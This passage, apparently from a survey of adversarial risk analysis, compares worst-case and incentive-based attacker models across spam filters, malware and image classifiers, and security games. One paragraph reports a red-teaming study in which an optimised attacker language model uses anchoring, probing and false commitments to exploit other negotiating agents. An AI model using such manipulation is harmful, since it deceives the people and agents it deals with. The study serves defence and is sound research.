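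Each extra level also requires more judgments. To forecast a level-1 attacker, the defender needs his utilities, his probabilities for the outcomes, and his beliefs about her choice. To derive his beliefs about her choice instead of guessing them, she needs the utilities, the probabilities and the forecast that he attributes to her. Every further level replaces one judgment with three that are further from anything she can observe.

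Some analysts stop adding levels of reasoning because of evidence about how people think. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which players rarely went beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. Camacho and colleagues stop the defender at level 2, so their attacker maximizes expected utility but believes that the defender doesn't think about him. Other analysts continue until their information runs out, then use a distribution that favors no particular answer. Rios Insua and colleagues recommend this approach. They also describe a defender in a repeated game who assigns a probability to each of several models of her opponent and updates those probabilities as she sees what he does.

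A distribution that seems to favor no answer can still strongly affect the forecast. The bank's 73% assumes that all values of q are equally likely. If the bank thought higher values were more likely, in proportion to q, its forecast for large purchases would be 0.73², or 53%. It probably has little evidence for choosing between these assumptions, so it should check whether both lead to the same rule. With the $600 cost, the strict rule is cheaper at 73%, but at 53% the lax rule costs $728 and the strict one $737.

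### Spam filters

The second filter of Dalvi and colleagues, described earlier, required the spammer's exact gains and costs. Naveiro and colleagues replaced these with probability distributions in their method, ACRA (adversarial classification based on adversarial risk analysis).

An ordinary naive Bayes filter considers only the message it receives. ACRA also considers every message that the spammer might have started from. It calculates

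probability of receiving x′ from a spammer = Σ P(x among undisguised spam) × P(spammer turns x into x′),

where the sum runs over the possible originals x, including x′ itself. The last factor is an attack forecast, which ACRA makes by drawing gains, costs and beliefs for the spammer and counting how often this disguise would be his best choice.

For example, suppose a message contains the word "meeting", which is rare in spam. Messages exactly like it make up 0.4% of legitimate mail and 0.05% of undisguised spam. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an ordinary filter would let the message through. But the same message without "meeting" makes up 1% of undisguised spam. Suppose the forecast is that the spammer would add the word to such a message with probability 0.6 and would leave alone messages that already contain it. The message's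 expected share of spam is then 0.05% + 0.6 × 1% = 0.65%, so the filter should block it. The filter should block the message whenever the forecast probability of adding the word is above 0.35. Under common knowledge, the forecast for each disguise would be either 0 or 1.

Naveiro and colleagues tested ACRA on 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, recording only which of 54 words each email contained. They trained on three-quarters of the emails, tested on the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different splits. The simulated spammer could add one word to each message.

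| Filter and test messages | Accuracy | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, no attack | 88.6% | 19.0% |
| Naive Bayes, attacked | 76.1% | 50.0% |
| ACRA, attacked | 91.9% | 17.7% |

ACRA wrongly blocked 1.9% of legitimate messages. Naveiro and colleagues and Rios Insua and colleagues both give the rate for naive Bayes as 68%, which must be an error. A filter that blocked 68% of legitimate mail and missed 19% of spam would be only about 51% accurate on these emails. Naive Bayes's accuracy of 88.6% implies that it wrongly blocked between 6% and 7% of legitimate mail, and another table by Naveiro and colleagues gives 6.6% for the same filter and emails. ACRA still wrongly blocked less legitimate mail than naive Bayes, but the improvement is far smaller than the printed figures imply.

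ACRA did better under attack than the ordinary filter did without an attack. Naveiro and colleagues explain that adding a word takes so little effort that the simulated spammer almost always does it. ACRA therefore lets through a legitimate message that looks like undisguised spam, because a spammer would probably have disguised it. This works only if spammers do disguise their messages. A spammer who sent undisguised messages might get more of them past ACRA than past the ordinary filter, and the test included no such spammer.

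The test also favored ACRA by giving the defender better knowledge of the spammer than any real defender would have. Naveiro and colleagues used narrow distributions centered on the simulated spammer's true values. The spammer valued a success at 5, and the defender's distribution for that value had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. His cost for adding a word was 0.5, and she assumed it was between 0.4 and 0.6.

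They then tested cases where the spammer's beliefs about the filter differed from those the defender expected. When the differences were small, ACRA and a common-knowledge version of the filter performed about equally well, and ACRA did worse if it allowed for too much uncertainty. When the differences were large, ACRA did better, and its accuracy stayed above 87% throughout. This is good evidence for using a distribution instead of a single guess. But the spammer's beliefs varied around the values the defender expected, so the test doesn't cover a defender whose guesses are all wrong in the same direction.

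ACRA also did well on three collections of email when the spammer could add two words. The version in this test saved time by considering only a sample of the possible originals.

| Emails | Accuracy, naive Bayes | Accuracy, ACRA | Spam missed, naive Bayes | Spam missed, ACRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 72.4% | 90.4% | 60.1% | 18.7% |
| Enron-Spam | 53.4% | 82.4% | 100% | 30.5% |
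| Ling-Spam | 80.0% | 95.8% | 100% | 5.7% |

### Malware and image classifiers

ACRA needs a classifier that estimates how likely a spam message is to be the given message, but many classifiers estimate only how likely the given message is to be spam. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks A Bayesian Approach* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) removes this restriction with AB-ACRA. This method generates typical inputs, simulates what an attacker would do to each one, and keeps the originals for which the result is close enough to the input the defender received. It then averages the classifier's predictions for those originals.

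They tested it on trojans, adware, viruses and harmless programs, each described by the presence or absence of 76 features. The simulated attacker could change one feature of a malicious program.

| Defence | Test programs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unaltered | 68% |
| None | Attacked | 52% |
| Treat all originals one change away as equally likely | Attacked | 52% |
| AB-ACRA | Attacked | 66% |

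The comparison between the bottom two rows is the most informative. Both defences allow for a change to one feature, but only AB-ACRA forecasts which change the attacker would want. Knowing that someone might have altered the program did not help, while the forecast recovered almost everything lost to the attack. But Gallego and colleagues again centered the defender's distributions on the simulated attacker's own utilities and probabilities, so the results show how much a good forecast helps. A defender with a poor forecast might do no better than the 52% she would get by treating all changes alike.

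Simulating the attacker every time an input arrives would take too long for large neural networks, so Gallego and colleagues simulate attacks during training instead. They randomly vary the strength of the attack and the number of steps, add random noise, and model the attacker as uncertain about the network's parameters. On handwritten digits, this made a small network more robust to two standard attacks than ordinary adversarial training did. But the simulated attackers all try to maximize the network's error, so the forecast covers how they attack but not what they might gain. Other researchers have trained classifiers against a range of attacker utilities, which is closer to the fraud example.

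### The cost of computing a forecast

A forecast can take a lot of computing, because the defender has to solve the attacker's problem again for every defence and every draw. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (El-Amine, 2021) measured the computing needed in a war game. A commander divides her forces among several battlefields in steps of 10%, without knowing how much her opponent values each battlefield. He sees her division and then divides his own forces.

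| Battlefields | Options for each side | Calculations needed | Time, exact method | Time, El-Amine's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 1.2 million | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 3 | 66 | 4.4 billion | 9 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 4 | 286 | 8 trillion | 10 hours | 4.7 hours |
| 5 | 1,001 | 10 quadrillion | 43 days | 44 hours |

The exact method's times come from a game that El-Amine designed to have algebraic shortcuts. Without them, the method took 26 minutes to solve a game with two battlefields and could not feasibly solve one with three. El-Amine's own method, which needs no shortcuts, simulates every option a few times and then uses most of the remaining simulations on those that look best or are hard to tell apart. It does the same for the opponent's options. It found the best division of forces in all four games.

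Spam filters have a similar problem. If the spammer could change any of the 54 words, every message would have 2⁵⁴, or about 18 quadrillion, possible originals. Naveiro and colleagues reduce this number by limiting how many words the spammer can add. ACRA can also use a sample of the originals instead of all of them. With one added word and a sample of half the originals, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 90.5%, and the typical message took half as long to process. With a sample of a tenth, accuracy was 84.1%, still better than the ordinary filter under attack.

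Camacho and colleagues use a different shortcut, *augmented probability simulation*. Most methods alternate between simulating the attacker and optimizing the defence. This one samples defences, attacks and outcomes together, so that each combination appears in proportion to its probability times the defender's utility. A defence with twice the expected utility then appears twice as often, and the defender picks the one that appears most. The method also handles games in which each side moves several times and can choose from a continuous range of options.

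Its main difficulty is telling apart defences that are almost equally good. If two have expected utilities of 100 and 98, they appear in 50.5% and 49.5% of the samples, so reliably identifying the better one takes many thousands of samples. This may not matter much in practice, since a defender who picks the slightly worse one loses little.

### How much it helps to model the opponent

The spam and malware experiments compare a defender who models the attacker with one who ignores him, but they don't include a defender who models an attacker who isn't there. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues, 2026) tests both mistakes. A traveler moves around a grid of 36 points. Each step has a cost, and she collects a payoff the first time she reaches a point, but she knows the costs and payoffs only roughly in advance. At each turn, an opponent can cut the payoff at one neighboring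 point by 30%. The paper's example is a military convoy in a city, where an insurgent leader must guess which intersection it will go to next.

The opponent follows one of two rules. He either cuts the payoff at the best neighboring point, or expects the traveler to avoid that point and usually cuts the payoff at the second-best one. A traveler who models him starts by assuming the two rules are equally likely. When a payoff is lower than she expected, she revises these probabilities based on how likely each rule was to produce it.

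In an illustrative run by Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues, the traveler earned 56.56 without an opponent, 29.63 when she ignored a real one, and 41.24 when she modeled him. Modeling usually helped less than this. Across 100 grids and several ways of planning a route, the traveler averaged about 70 without an opponent and between 30 and 40 with one. Modeling a real opponent added nearly 5 points on average, a small part of what she lost to him. Most of the loss came from his power to cut payoffs, which a forecast doesn't remove. The opponent also always followed one of the two rules she was considering, and the gain might have been smaller if he had done something else.

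A traveler who modeled an opponent who wasn't there lost nearly 5 points, because she needlessly avoided good points. Since the gain and the loss are about the same size, a traveler who must either model an opponent or ignore him should model him only if she thinks he is more likely than not to be there.

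## Comparing gray-box planning with black-box and worst-case planning

The bank in the fraud example knows that thieves will come, so it has to decide which kind of thief to plan for, whereas the traveler on the grid had to decide whether to model an opponent at all. The table gives the bank's average fraud loss per attempt when a blocked thief loses $300.

| Model of the thief | What he does | Loss, lax rule | Loss, strict rule |
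|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, picks an amount at random | Large or small at even odds | $695 | $140 |
| Gray-box, unsure of the rule | Large with probability 73% | $927 | $122 |
| Perfect knowledge, maximizes expected utility | Large if lax, small if strict | $1,200 | $180 |
| Worst case | Whichever costs the bank more | $1,200 | $180 |

Better-informed thieves do more harm under the lax rule, but under the strict rule the gray-box thief does less harm than one who picks at random. This is because he usually judges the large purchase a better bet, and the strict rule blocks 95% of those. A defender therefore can't assume that the black-box figure is the least she will lose.

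The black-box figures also depend on how an ignorant thief chooses. One who maximizes expected utility and thinks the two rules equally likely always tries the large purchase, as shown earlier, so a lax bank loses as much to him as to a thief who knows everything. Researchers who study image classifiers often underestimate the black-box attacker. Fenaux and colleagues point out that earlier tests of substitute-model attacks used only undefended substitutes, as if the attacker never considered that the target might be defended. They found that this can understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73.

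The perfect-knowledge and worst-case rows are the same here because the bank loses what the thief gains. They differ if each blocked purchase also costs the bank $200, as in an earlier version of the example. A strict bank then loses $200 per attempt to a thief who knows its rule, $266 under the gray-box forecast and $290 in the worst case. The worst-case thief makes large purchases that lose him $185 each on average, just to cost the bank another $90. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) calls this "self-sabotage". It arises when researchers train one AI agent to minimize another's reward in a game where the two share some interests. The agent learns to hurt itself along with its opponent, so the opponent prepares for behavior that no self-interested player would show.

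### How sure the bank must be of its forecast

The strict rule also blocks more honest customers. Suppose this costs the bank $900 per fraud attempt, instead of the $600 assumed earlier.

| Model of the thief | Total cost, lax rule | Total cost, strict rule | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, random | $695 | $1,040 | Lax |
| Gray-box | $927 | $1,022 | Lax |
| Perfect knowledge or worst case | $1,200 | $1,080 | Strict |

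The strict rule reduces fraud losses by $555 if thieves pick at random, by $805 under the gray-box forecast and by $1,020 if thieves know the rule. If blocking honest customers costs less than $555, the strict rule is better under all three models, and if it costs more than $1,020, the lax rule is better under all three. The bank needs to settle which model is right only if the cost is between these figures.

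At $900 the choice of rule does matter. The lax rule costs the bank $120 more per attempt than the strict rule if thieves know the rule, and $95 less if the gray-box forecast is right. Let p be the probability that the gray-box forecast is right, with the perfect-knowledge model as the only alternative. The lax rule is better when 95p > 120(1 − p), or when p is above about 56%.

The bank's choice also depends on how long the forecast stays right. Suppose thieves need three months to work out which rule the bank uses, and the bank changes its rule only once a year. The gray-box forecast applies for at most a quarter of the year, so the strict rule is cheaper even if the forecast is perfect at the start. A bank that can change its rule quickly could use the lax rule for three months and then switch.

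### Adversarial and strategic training

The bank can compare its two rules by hand. A neural network has too many possible settings for that, so the defender has to build her assumption about the attacker into the training. Adversarial training, described earlier, uses the worst-case assumption. It looks for the classifier f that solves

min over f of E[ max over δ of loss(y, f(x + δ)) ],

where x is an input, y its correct label, δ an alteration within the allowed limits, and E the average over the data. In practice, the training program searches for the most damaging alteration of each training image, adjusts the network to classify the altered images correctly, and repeats. This attacker gains equally from every error. He is as happy to have a dog labeled a cat as to have it labeled a truck.

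Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, propose *strategic training*, in which the attacker gains only from some errors. They describe his incentives with a utility matrix u, which has a row for each correct label and a column for each label the classifier might give. An entry is 1 if he gains from that result and 0 if he doesn't. This is the matrix for an attacker who gains only from changing the type of object, reduced to three labels:

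| Correct label | Classified as dog | Classified as cat | Classified as truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Truck | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The worst-case attacker's matrix has a 1 everywhere except on the diagonal, where the classifier is correct. An attacker with matrix u chooses the alteration δ_u that gives him the highest u(y, f(x + δ)). Strategic training uses these alterations instead of the most damaging ones. The attacker knows the classifier completely and faces no penalty for an alteration within the limits. The method therefore tests the value of knowing an attacker's aims, separately from any uncertainty he has about the system.

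A defender who is unsure of the matrix can choose a set U of plausible ones and solve

min over f of max over u in U of E[ loss(y, f(x + δ_u)) ].

If U contains every possible matrix, this is adversarial training. If it contains only a matrix of zeros, nobody has a reason to attack, and it is ordinary training. For any set in between, Ehrenberg and colleagues derive the ordering

lowest clean error ≤ lowest strategic error ≤ lowest adversarial error.

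Clean error is the error on unaltered inputs. Each term is the lowest error any classifier could reach against that term's kind of attacker, and an attacker with fewer ways to gain has fewer attacks worth making. The ordering assumes that the attacker gains nothing from a correct label. A seller who wants his goods rated as highly as possible breaks this assumption, because if the classifier underrates a good item, he may gain by altering it in a way that corrects the mistake.

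A large set of matrices doesn't have to make training slow. With ten labels and one target for each, there are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible matrices. But an attacker's target for dogs doesn't affect his target for trucks, so the program can search for the worst target one label at a time. Sometimes the defender can cover the whole set with a single matrix. For example, to prepare for every attacker who gains only from changing the type of object, she can train against one who gains from all such changes. If she has probabilities for the matrices, she can average over them instead of taking the maximum, which is close to adversarial risk analysis.

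### What correct incentives are worth

Ehrenberg and colleagues ran most of their tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. Attackers could change each color value by at most 8 steps on the 255-step scale. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet18, a widely used network, when the assumed attacker gains only if the classifier mistakes an animal for a vehicle or vice versa.

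| Training | Unaltered images | Assumed attacks | Worst-case attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Strategic | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |

Strategic training scored 6.0 percentage points higher than adversarial training on the assumed attacks and 5.3 points higher on unaltered images. It scored 12.1 points lower on worst-case attacks, but still did far better on them than ordinary training.

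The gain was smaller for an attacker who wants images mistaken for similar classes, such as a dog for a cat. Strategic training scored 52.5% against him, compared with 49.6% for adversarial training. It also did slightly worse on unaltered images, at 78.9% compared with 79.8%, and scored 40.7% on worst-case attacks. Worst-case attacks mostly cause confusion between similar classes, because those errors are the easiest to produce. An attacker who prefers similar classes therefore behaves much like the worst-case attacker, and knowing his aims adds little.

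Ehrenberg and colleagues repeated the comparison with three network architectures on German road signs, which they grouped into types by shape. Strategic training gained between 6.0 and 13.0 points against attackers who change the type, and between 0.3 and 11.1 against those who stay within it. Some of the gain depends on batch size, the number of images processed between adjustments to the network. Against an attacker who stays within the type, ResNet18 gained 9.5 points when strategic and adversarial training used different batch sizes, but 1.6 when strategic training used the same size as adversarial training. Using the size that suits each method is defensible, but the larger gain then reflects batch size as well as the incentives.

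Strategic training failed to improve on adversarial training in only one case, on a dataset with 100 labels in 20 categories. Against an attacker who changes the category, one network scored 20.2% with strategic training and 20.5% with adversarial training. About 95% of the wrong labels are in a different category, so assuming that the attacker changes the category rules out hardly any attacks. Assuming that he stays within the category rules out about 95% of the wrong labels, and strategic training then gained 3.4 points on one network and 6.4 on another.

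The largest gains came when the defender knew the one label the attacker wanted for each kind of image. With ten labels, ResNet18 averaged 76.6% after strategic training and 68.6% after adversarial training. With 100 labels, the scores were 76.4% and 50.5%. But the 76.4% is suspicious, because the same network scored only 53.9% on unaltered images, and an attack shouldn't make a classifier more accurate. The attacker's target depends on the correct label, so the network has probably learned to recognize the correct label from the direction of the alteration. A real attacker who noticed this would stop altering images when he had no chance of success.

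These experiments also suggest that worst-case accuracy is usually too pessimistic as a forecast of how well existing defences will perform. The adversarially trained ResNet18 was 45.5% accurate against the worst-case attacker. Against attackers with one target per label, its accuracy averaged 69.9% and ranged from 59.8% to 77.3%.

### When the assumed incentives are wrong

In all of the comparisons on assumed attacks, and in Gallego and colleagues' test of AB-ACRA on malware, the defender was right about the attacker's incentives. Ehrenberg and colleagues also tested a case where the defender is wrong about them, and the attacker knows which errors the training ignored and aims for exactly those. The table shows the results for VGG, another common network, on the ten-label photographs.

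| Assumed attacker | Real attacker | Strategic training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the type | Changes the type | 69.8% | 56.8% |
| Changes the type | Stays within the type | 23.8% | 46.4% |
| Stays within the type | Stays within the type | 50.9% | 46.4% |
| Stays within the type | Changes the type | 48.5% | 56.8% |

Assuming that the attacker changes the type gains 13.0 points if the assumption is right and loses 22.6 if it is wrong. As with the bank's forecast, slightly better than even odds are therefore not enough to justify it. On attacked images, the defender needs to be more than about 63% sure that the attacker changes the type. The threshold for assuming that the attacker stays within the type is about 65%.

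Most systems also receive many unaltered inputs. On those, the network trained for changes of type was 80.3% accurate, compared with 67.7% for the adversarially trained network. Even if every attacker had incentives it wasn't trained for, the network trained for changes of type would make fewer errors overall than the adversarially trained one if attackers altered less than about 36% of the images. Below about 27%, a network with ordinary training would make fewer errors than either. These thresholds count all errors as equally bad. If a missed attack is much worse than an ordinary mistake, both thresholds are lower.

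A defender who understands the attacker's aims can still misjudge his costs. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies a defender who must commit to one classifier before seeing how people respond. People change their features when acceptance is worth more to them than the change costs.

A simple version has only one feature, a score. Good applicants' scores average 2 and bad applicants' average −2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If nobody alters their score, accepting everyone above 0 is right 97.7% of the time. But if anyone can raise their score by 1 point, the defender should raise the threshold to 1. This restores the accuracy, because the people who pass are those who started above 0.

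If people can really move 3 points, everyone who started above −2 will get over that threshold, including half of the bad applicants, and accuracy will fall to 75%. If they can move 1.2 points instead of 1, accuracy will fall only to 97.5%, so small errors about how far people will move do little harm in this example.

A small error in the estimated cost can cause a large error in the predicted movement. If acceptance is worth $1 and a point costs 10 cents, people will pay for up to 10 points. If a point costs 5 cents, they will pay for up to 20. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld find that the damage is greatest for features that cost the least to change and grows with the number of features. They also prove that for any two different cost matrices, some data allow a perfect classifier under each, but a classifier that is perfect under one does no better than chance under the other. The proof concerns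 the least favorable data, so a defender may do much better in practice, but cannot have a guarantee without assumptions about the data.

Deliberately underestimating costs doesn't solve the problem. If the defender expects people to move 3 points when they can move only 1, she sets the threshold at 3 and rejects half the good applicants. Accuracy is again 75%. The lower bound on costs discussed earlier protects against attackers, but Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also count the honest people who can no longer reach the threshold.

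*Strategic Classification* (2015) is more encouraging. Its classifier, built on a cost function with the wrong weights and the wrong form, still beat a support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignores strategic behavior, even when people altered their features only a little. The two findings are compatible because *Strategic Classification* compares a wrong model of people's behavior with no model, on one dataset, while Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld compare a wrong model with the right one and look for data on which the wrong one fails. A defender who doubts her cost estimates therefore has more reason to hedge them than to ignore the attacker.

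### Hedging across attacker models

Ehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the defender hedge by training against the attacker she expects with probability 1 − ε and against a randomly chosen alternative with probability ε. They tested this with attackers who have one target per label. When the defender expected the right attacker, strategic training with ε at 0.8 still beat adversarial training, even for the attacker hardest to defend against.

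When the defender expected the wrong attacker, the experiments measured accuracy against the most harmful alternative. Raising ε helped, but even with ε at 1 the classifier did worse than an adversarially trained one, because spreading the training evenly over all the alternatives prepares a classifier for the average attacker, not the worst. The results were better when the defender was wrong about the exact targets but right that the attacker wanted to change the type of object. Against the easiest attacker of this kind, strategic training caught up with adversarial training as ε rose and moved slightly ahead at about 0.7. Knowing roughly what the attacker wants may therefore be enough if the defender doesn't rely too heavily on the details.

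Another way to hedge is to use the worst-case attack only as a fallback. In one experiment, the attacker had two targets for each label and preferred one of them. The training program first searched for an alteration that reached a target he wanted, and if it found none, it used the most damaging alteration.

| Training | Preferred target easy to reach | Preferred target hard to reach | Worst-case attacks |
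|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives only | 63.1% | 57.4% | 30% to 31% |
| Incentives with worst-case fallback | 62.1% | 60.6% | 43% |
| Adversarial | 60.8% | 59.6% | 47.9% |

The fallback lost a point when the preferred target was easy to reach, but the classifier still outperformed adversarial training in both cases and regained most of the protection against worst-case attacks. It was also slightly more accurate than adversarial training on unaltered images. The margins are only about a point, so the fallback's main advantage is its low risk.

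Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld hedge by minimizing the largest error over a set of plausible costs. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) had proposed the same objective for a set of costs around the defender's best estimate. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld make this workable by using the fact that costs affect a linear classifier only through the furthest a person can move the score before the cost exceeds the benefit. For any such classifier, the program can find the worst costs by searching over that one number instead of all possible cost functions.

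A planner needs only a list of possibilities to minimize the largest error, but needs a probability for each one to minimize the average error. The two goals can lead to different choices, as they do for the bank at a $900 cost. If the bank considers all the models in the table and wants the lowest maximum cost, it picks the strict rule, which costs at most $1,080. If it wants the lowest average cost and gives 40% to the gray-box model, 40% to perfect knowledge and 20% to random thieves, it picks the lax rule, which costs $990 on average, compared with $1,049 for the strict one. Taking the maximum gives an unlikely model as much influence as a likely one, and adding enough unlikely models turns the hedge into worst-case planning.

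### The case for worst-case planning

A worst-case plan guarantees a limit on the bank's losses, which a forecast based on the thief's incentives cannot do. With the strict rule and the $900 cost, the bank pays at most $1,080 per attempt, whatever the thief knows, wants or believes, as long as he chooses one of the two purchases. Ehrenberg and colleagues concede that adversarial training is safer for a given limit on alterations, because it covers every aim an attacker might have.

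This matters most when the defender has little evidence about motives. A new system has no record of attacks, and a former employee with a grudge may not care about money. Attackers can also look for the gaps that an incentive-based defence leaves. An attacker who did this caused the fall to 23.8% in the VGG tests.

Forecasting is even harder when there are several attackers at once. A bank may face careful thieves, gamblers and automated programs in the same week. It could forecast each group separately and weight the forecasts by the groups' sizes, but it would have to know those sizes. Gallego and colleagues left the cases of several attackers and random attacks to later research. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) offers a partial solution for programs that always attack in the same way. The defender can account for them by adjusting her cost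 of false alarms, since flagging the kinds of messages they often send does some good. The rest of the game stays the same. This method doesn't cover programs that adapt, unless a utility function describes their long-run behavior.

Worst-case tests also have a use that doesn't depend on real attackers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats robustness as a measure of progress in machine learning, separate from ordinary accuracy. Researchers can then compare classifiers without agreeing on who would attack them. The paper also acknowledges that attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars, although researchers often use this threat to justify their work.

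### Replies to the case

The limit on losses holds only for the attacks that the defender included. In *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026) define the robust value of a decision as its lowest utility over a set of possible disturbances. They prove that this value is never higher than the utility without a disturbance, and they interpret this as what the defender gives up for robustness. They also prove that the value never rises as the set grows, so a defender who makes the set too small will think her decision safer than it is. If the bank's lax rule would also let through 60% of $5,000 purchases, the most it can lose to fraud per attempt is $3,000, not $1,200.

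Attackers often go outside the set. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match and need to evade software that recognizes the broadcast. They crop the picture or film a television screen. Their viewers can see the changes but don't mind, as long as they can follow the fight. A classifier that withstands every invisible change may still fail to recognize this video.

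Gilmer and colleagues conclude that most research on defences against small alterations addresses abstract games that don't correspond to any particular security problem. They ask researchers who study a game for security reasons to give at least one realistic example of an attacker who would have to follow its rules. A defender who uses a worst-case model still has to consider the attacker's motives. In the boxing example, to decide which alterations the model should allow, the defender has to know that the pirates need a watchable picture but not an undetectable change.

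Adversarial training doesn't guarantee even the protection it aims for, because the program searches for the most damaging alteration in repeated small steps and may miss it. Rios Insua and colleagues cite evidence that training on the standard version of this search does not fully protect neural networks. Other methods offer proven guarantees, but Fenaux and colleagues describe them as often impractical because they need so much computing.

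A defender who rarely meets an attacker also pays for adversarial training nearly all the time, through its lower accuracy on unaltered inputs.

A defender usually knows something about an attacker's motives. She may not know which road sign he wants to change, but she may be confident that he gains nothing from having one speed limit mistaken for a similar one. She can leave such errors out of the utility matrix and still prepare for all the others. The ResNet18 results suggest that this is worth doing if preventing the omitted errors through adversarial training would greatly reduce accuracy.

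An incentive-based model can reveal attacks that a defender wouldn't have listed. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) tested this on AI agents that negotiate in *Profit is the Red Team*. In one game, two language models had to agree on how to split 100 points. Each had a private cost of 30, so an agreement left 40 points of profit to share, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. One model played the attacker, and a search program repeatedly rewrote the attacker's instructions and kept the versions that earned the most. The program received only the attacker's profit, with no list of attacks and no judge to label them.

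Before the search, the attacker earned an average of 20 to 22 points from each of six target models, about half of the profit. Afterward, it earned 39 to 65. Earning more than 40 meant that the target had accepted a deal worse than walking away, and the attacker's average was above 40 against five of the six targets. GPT-OSS-120B lost 25 points a game. Across this and three other economic games, the attackers found tactics such as probing for information, anchoring (making an extreme opening demand to shift the other side's expectations) and false commitments. Wang and colleagues then turned the recorded games into short rules for the targets, and these rules stopped most of the attacks already seen.

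A fixed list of tricks would have missed some of these attacks, and a worst-case search might have found ways to ruin the negotiation without benefiting the attacker. But gray-box planning works only where the defender can quantify the attacker's gain, and it won't find attacks motivated by anything else.

### What each model needs, catches and misses

| Attacker the defender plans for | What she needs | What the plan catches | What it misses |
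|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, attacks at random or from a fixed list | The list and how often each attack occurs | Automated and careless attacks | Attackers who react to the defence or invent new attacks |
| Gray-box, maximizes expected utility | Estimates of his gains, costs and beliefs | Attacks that follow from partial or mistaken beliefs, and attackers who stay away | Attackers with other aims, and those who have learned the secret |
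| Perfect knowledge, maximizes expected utility | Estimates of his gains and costs | Insiders and attackers who have studied the system | Attacks made by mistake, such as large purchases at a strict bank |
| Any attacker in a set of plausible incentives | A list of aims he might have | Every aim on the list, usually with less loss of accuracy than worst-case training | Aims left off the list, especially if he knows what is missing |
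| Worst case | A list of possible attacks and a measure of harm | Every aim and level of knowledge, within the listed attacks | Attacks off the list, and the chance to save accuracy when attackers want less than maximal harm |
| A weighted mix of models | A probability for each model | The likelier attackers, with some protection against the others | Attackers outside all the models, and unlikely ones who do great harm |

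## Checking whether attackers maximize expected utility

Most of the forecasts so far assume that the attacker picks the attack with the highest expected utility. Researchers have tested this by paying people to play the attacker in simple games and by comparing forecasts with records of real poaching. An attacker may depart from the assumption by making errors, usually picking a good attack but not always the best one. Or he may weigh gains, losses and risks differently from a maximizer, which produces a pattern that a defender can learn.

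### Quantal response

The *quantal-response* model mentioned earlier makes better attacks more probable but none certain. Its usual formula is

q(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(b)),

where q(a) is the probability of attack a, U(a) is its expected utility to the attacker, and the sum runs over all his options b. The number λ measures how closely he follows expected utility. At λ = 0 he chooses at random, and as λ grows he approaches a perfect maximizer.

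The table applies the formula to the thief who knows the bank's rule and loses $300 when the bank blocks him, with λ set to 0.005 per dollar.

| Purchase | Value, strict rule | Probability | Value, lax rule | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | −$185 | 11% | $1,080 | 98% |
| $200 | $150 | 60% | $175 | 1% |
| None | $0 | 28% | $0 | Under 1% |

The same thief looks almost perfectly rational under the lax rule, where a mistake costs him over $900, but erratic under the strict rule, where his options are closer in value. A defender can therefore most safely assume that an attacker maximizes perfectly when one attack is far better than the rest.

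The defender can rely least on the assumption that attackers maximize expected utility when her defence barely makes an attack unprofitable. Suppose the bank has already stopped large purchases and is deciding whether to block 10% or 41% of small ones. Blocking 41% costs the bank an extra $150 per thief in annoyed customers, but makes a small purchase worth −$5 to the thief. A perfect maximizer would stay away, but the quantal-response thief hardly notices a $5 difference and attacks 49% of the time.

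| Small purchases blocked | Bank's cost, perfect maximizer | Bank's cost, quantal-response thief |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $180 | $122 |
| 41% | $150 | $208 |

The better policy against a perfect maximizer is the worse one against a thief who makes mistakes.

### People playing the attacker

In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began scheduling its security staff with software that assumes attackers perfectly maximize expected utility. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) tested that assumption in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, using an online game modeled on the airport's eight terminals. Three guards protect eight gates, and the player chooses one gate to open. He sees the probability of a guard at each gate and what both sides would win or lose there. This is all the information he needs to maximize expected utility, so the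 game tests only how he chooses.

Yang and colleagues recruited the players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid each one 50 cents plus a cent per point. Each version of the game combined one of seven sets of payoffs with one of ten plans for placing the guards, and at least 80 people played each version.

The next table shows one set of payoffs and the best plan against a perfect maximizer. The defender's scores follow from the payoffs and probabilities that Yang and colleagues list.

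| Gate | Player wins | Player loses if caught | Chance of a guard | Defender's expected score | Players who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 49% | −3.10 | 17% |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 53% | −1.52 | 6% |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 15% | −1.50 | 7% |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 36% | 1.88 | 1% |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 44% | −2.08 | 5% |
| 6 | 7 | 2 | 59% | 2.67 | 23% |
| 7 | 8 | 9 | 37% | 0.96 | 5% |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 7% | −4.02 | 36% |

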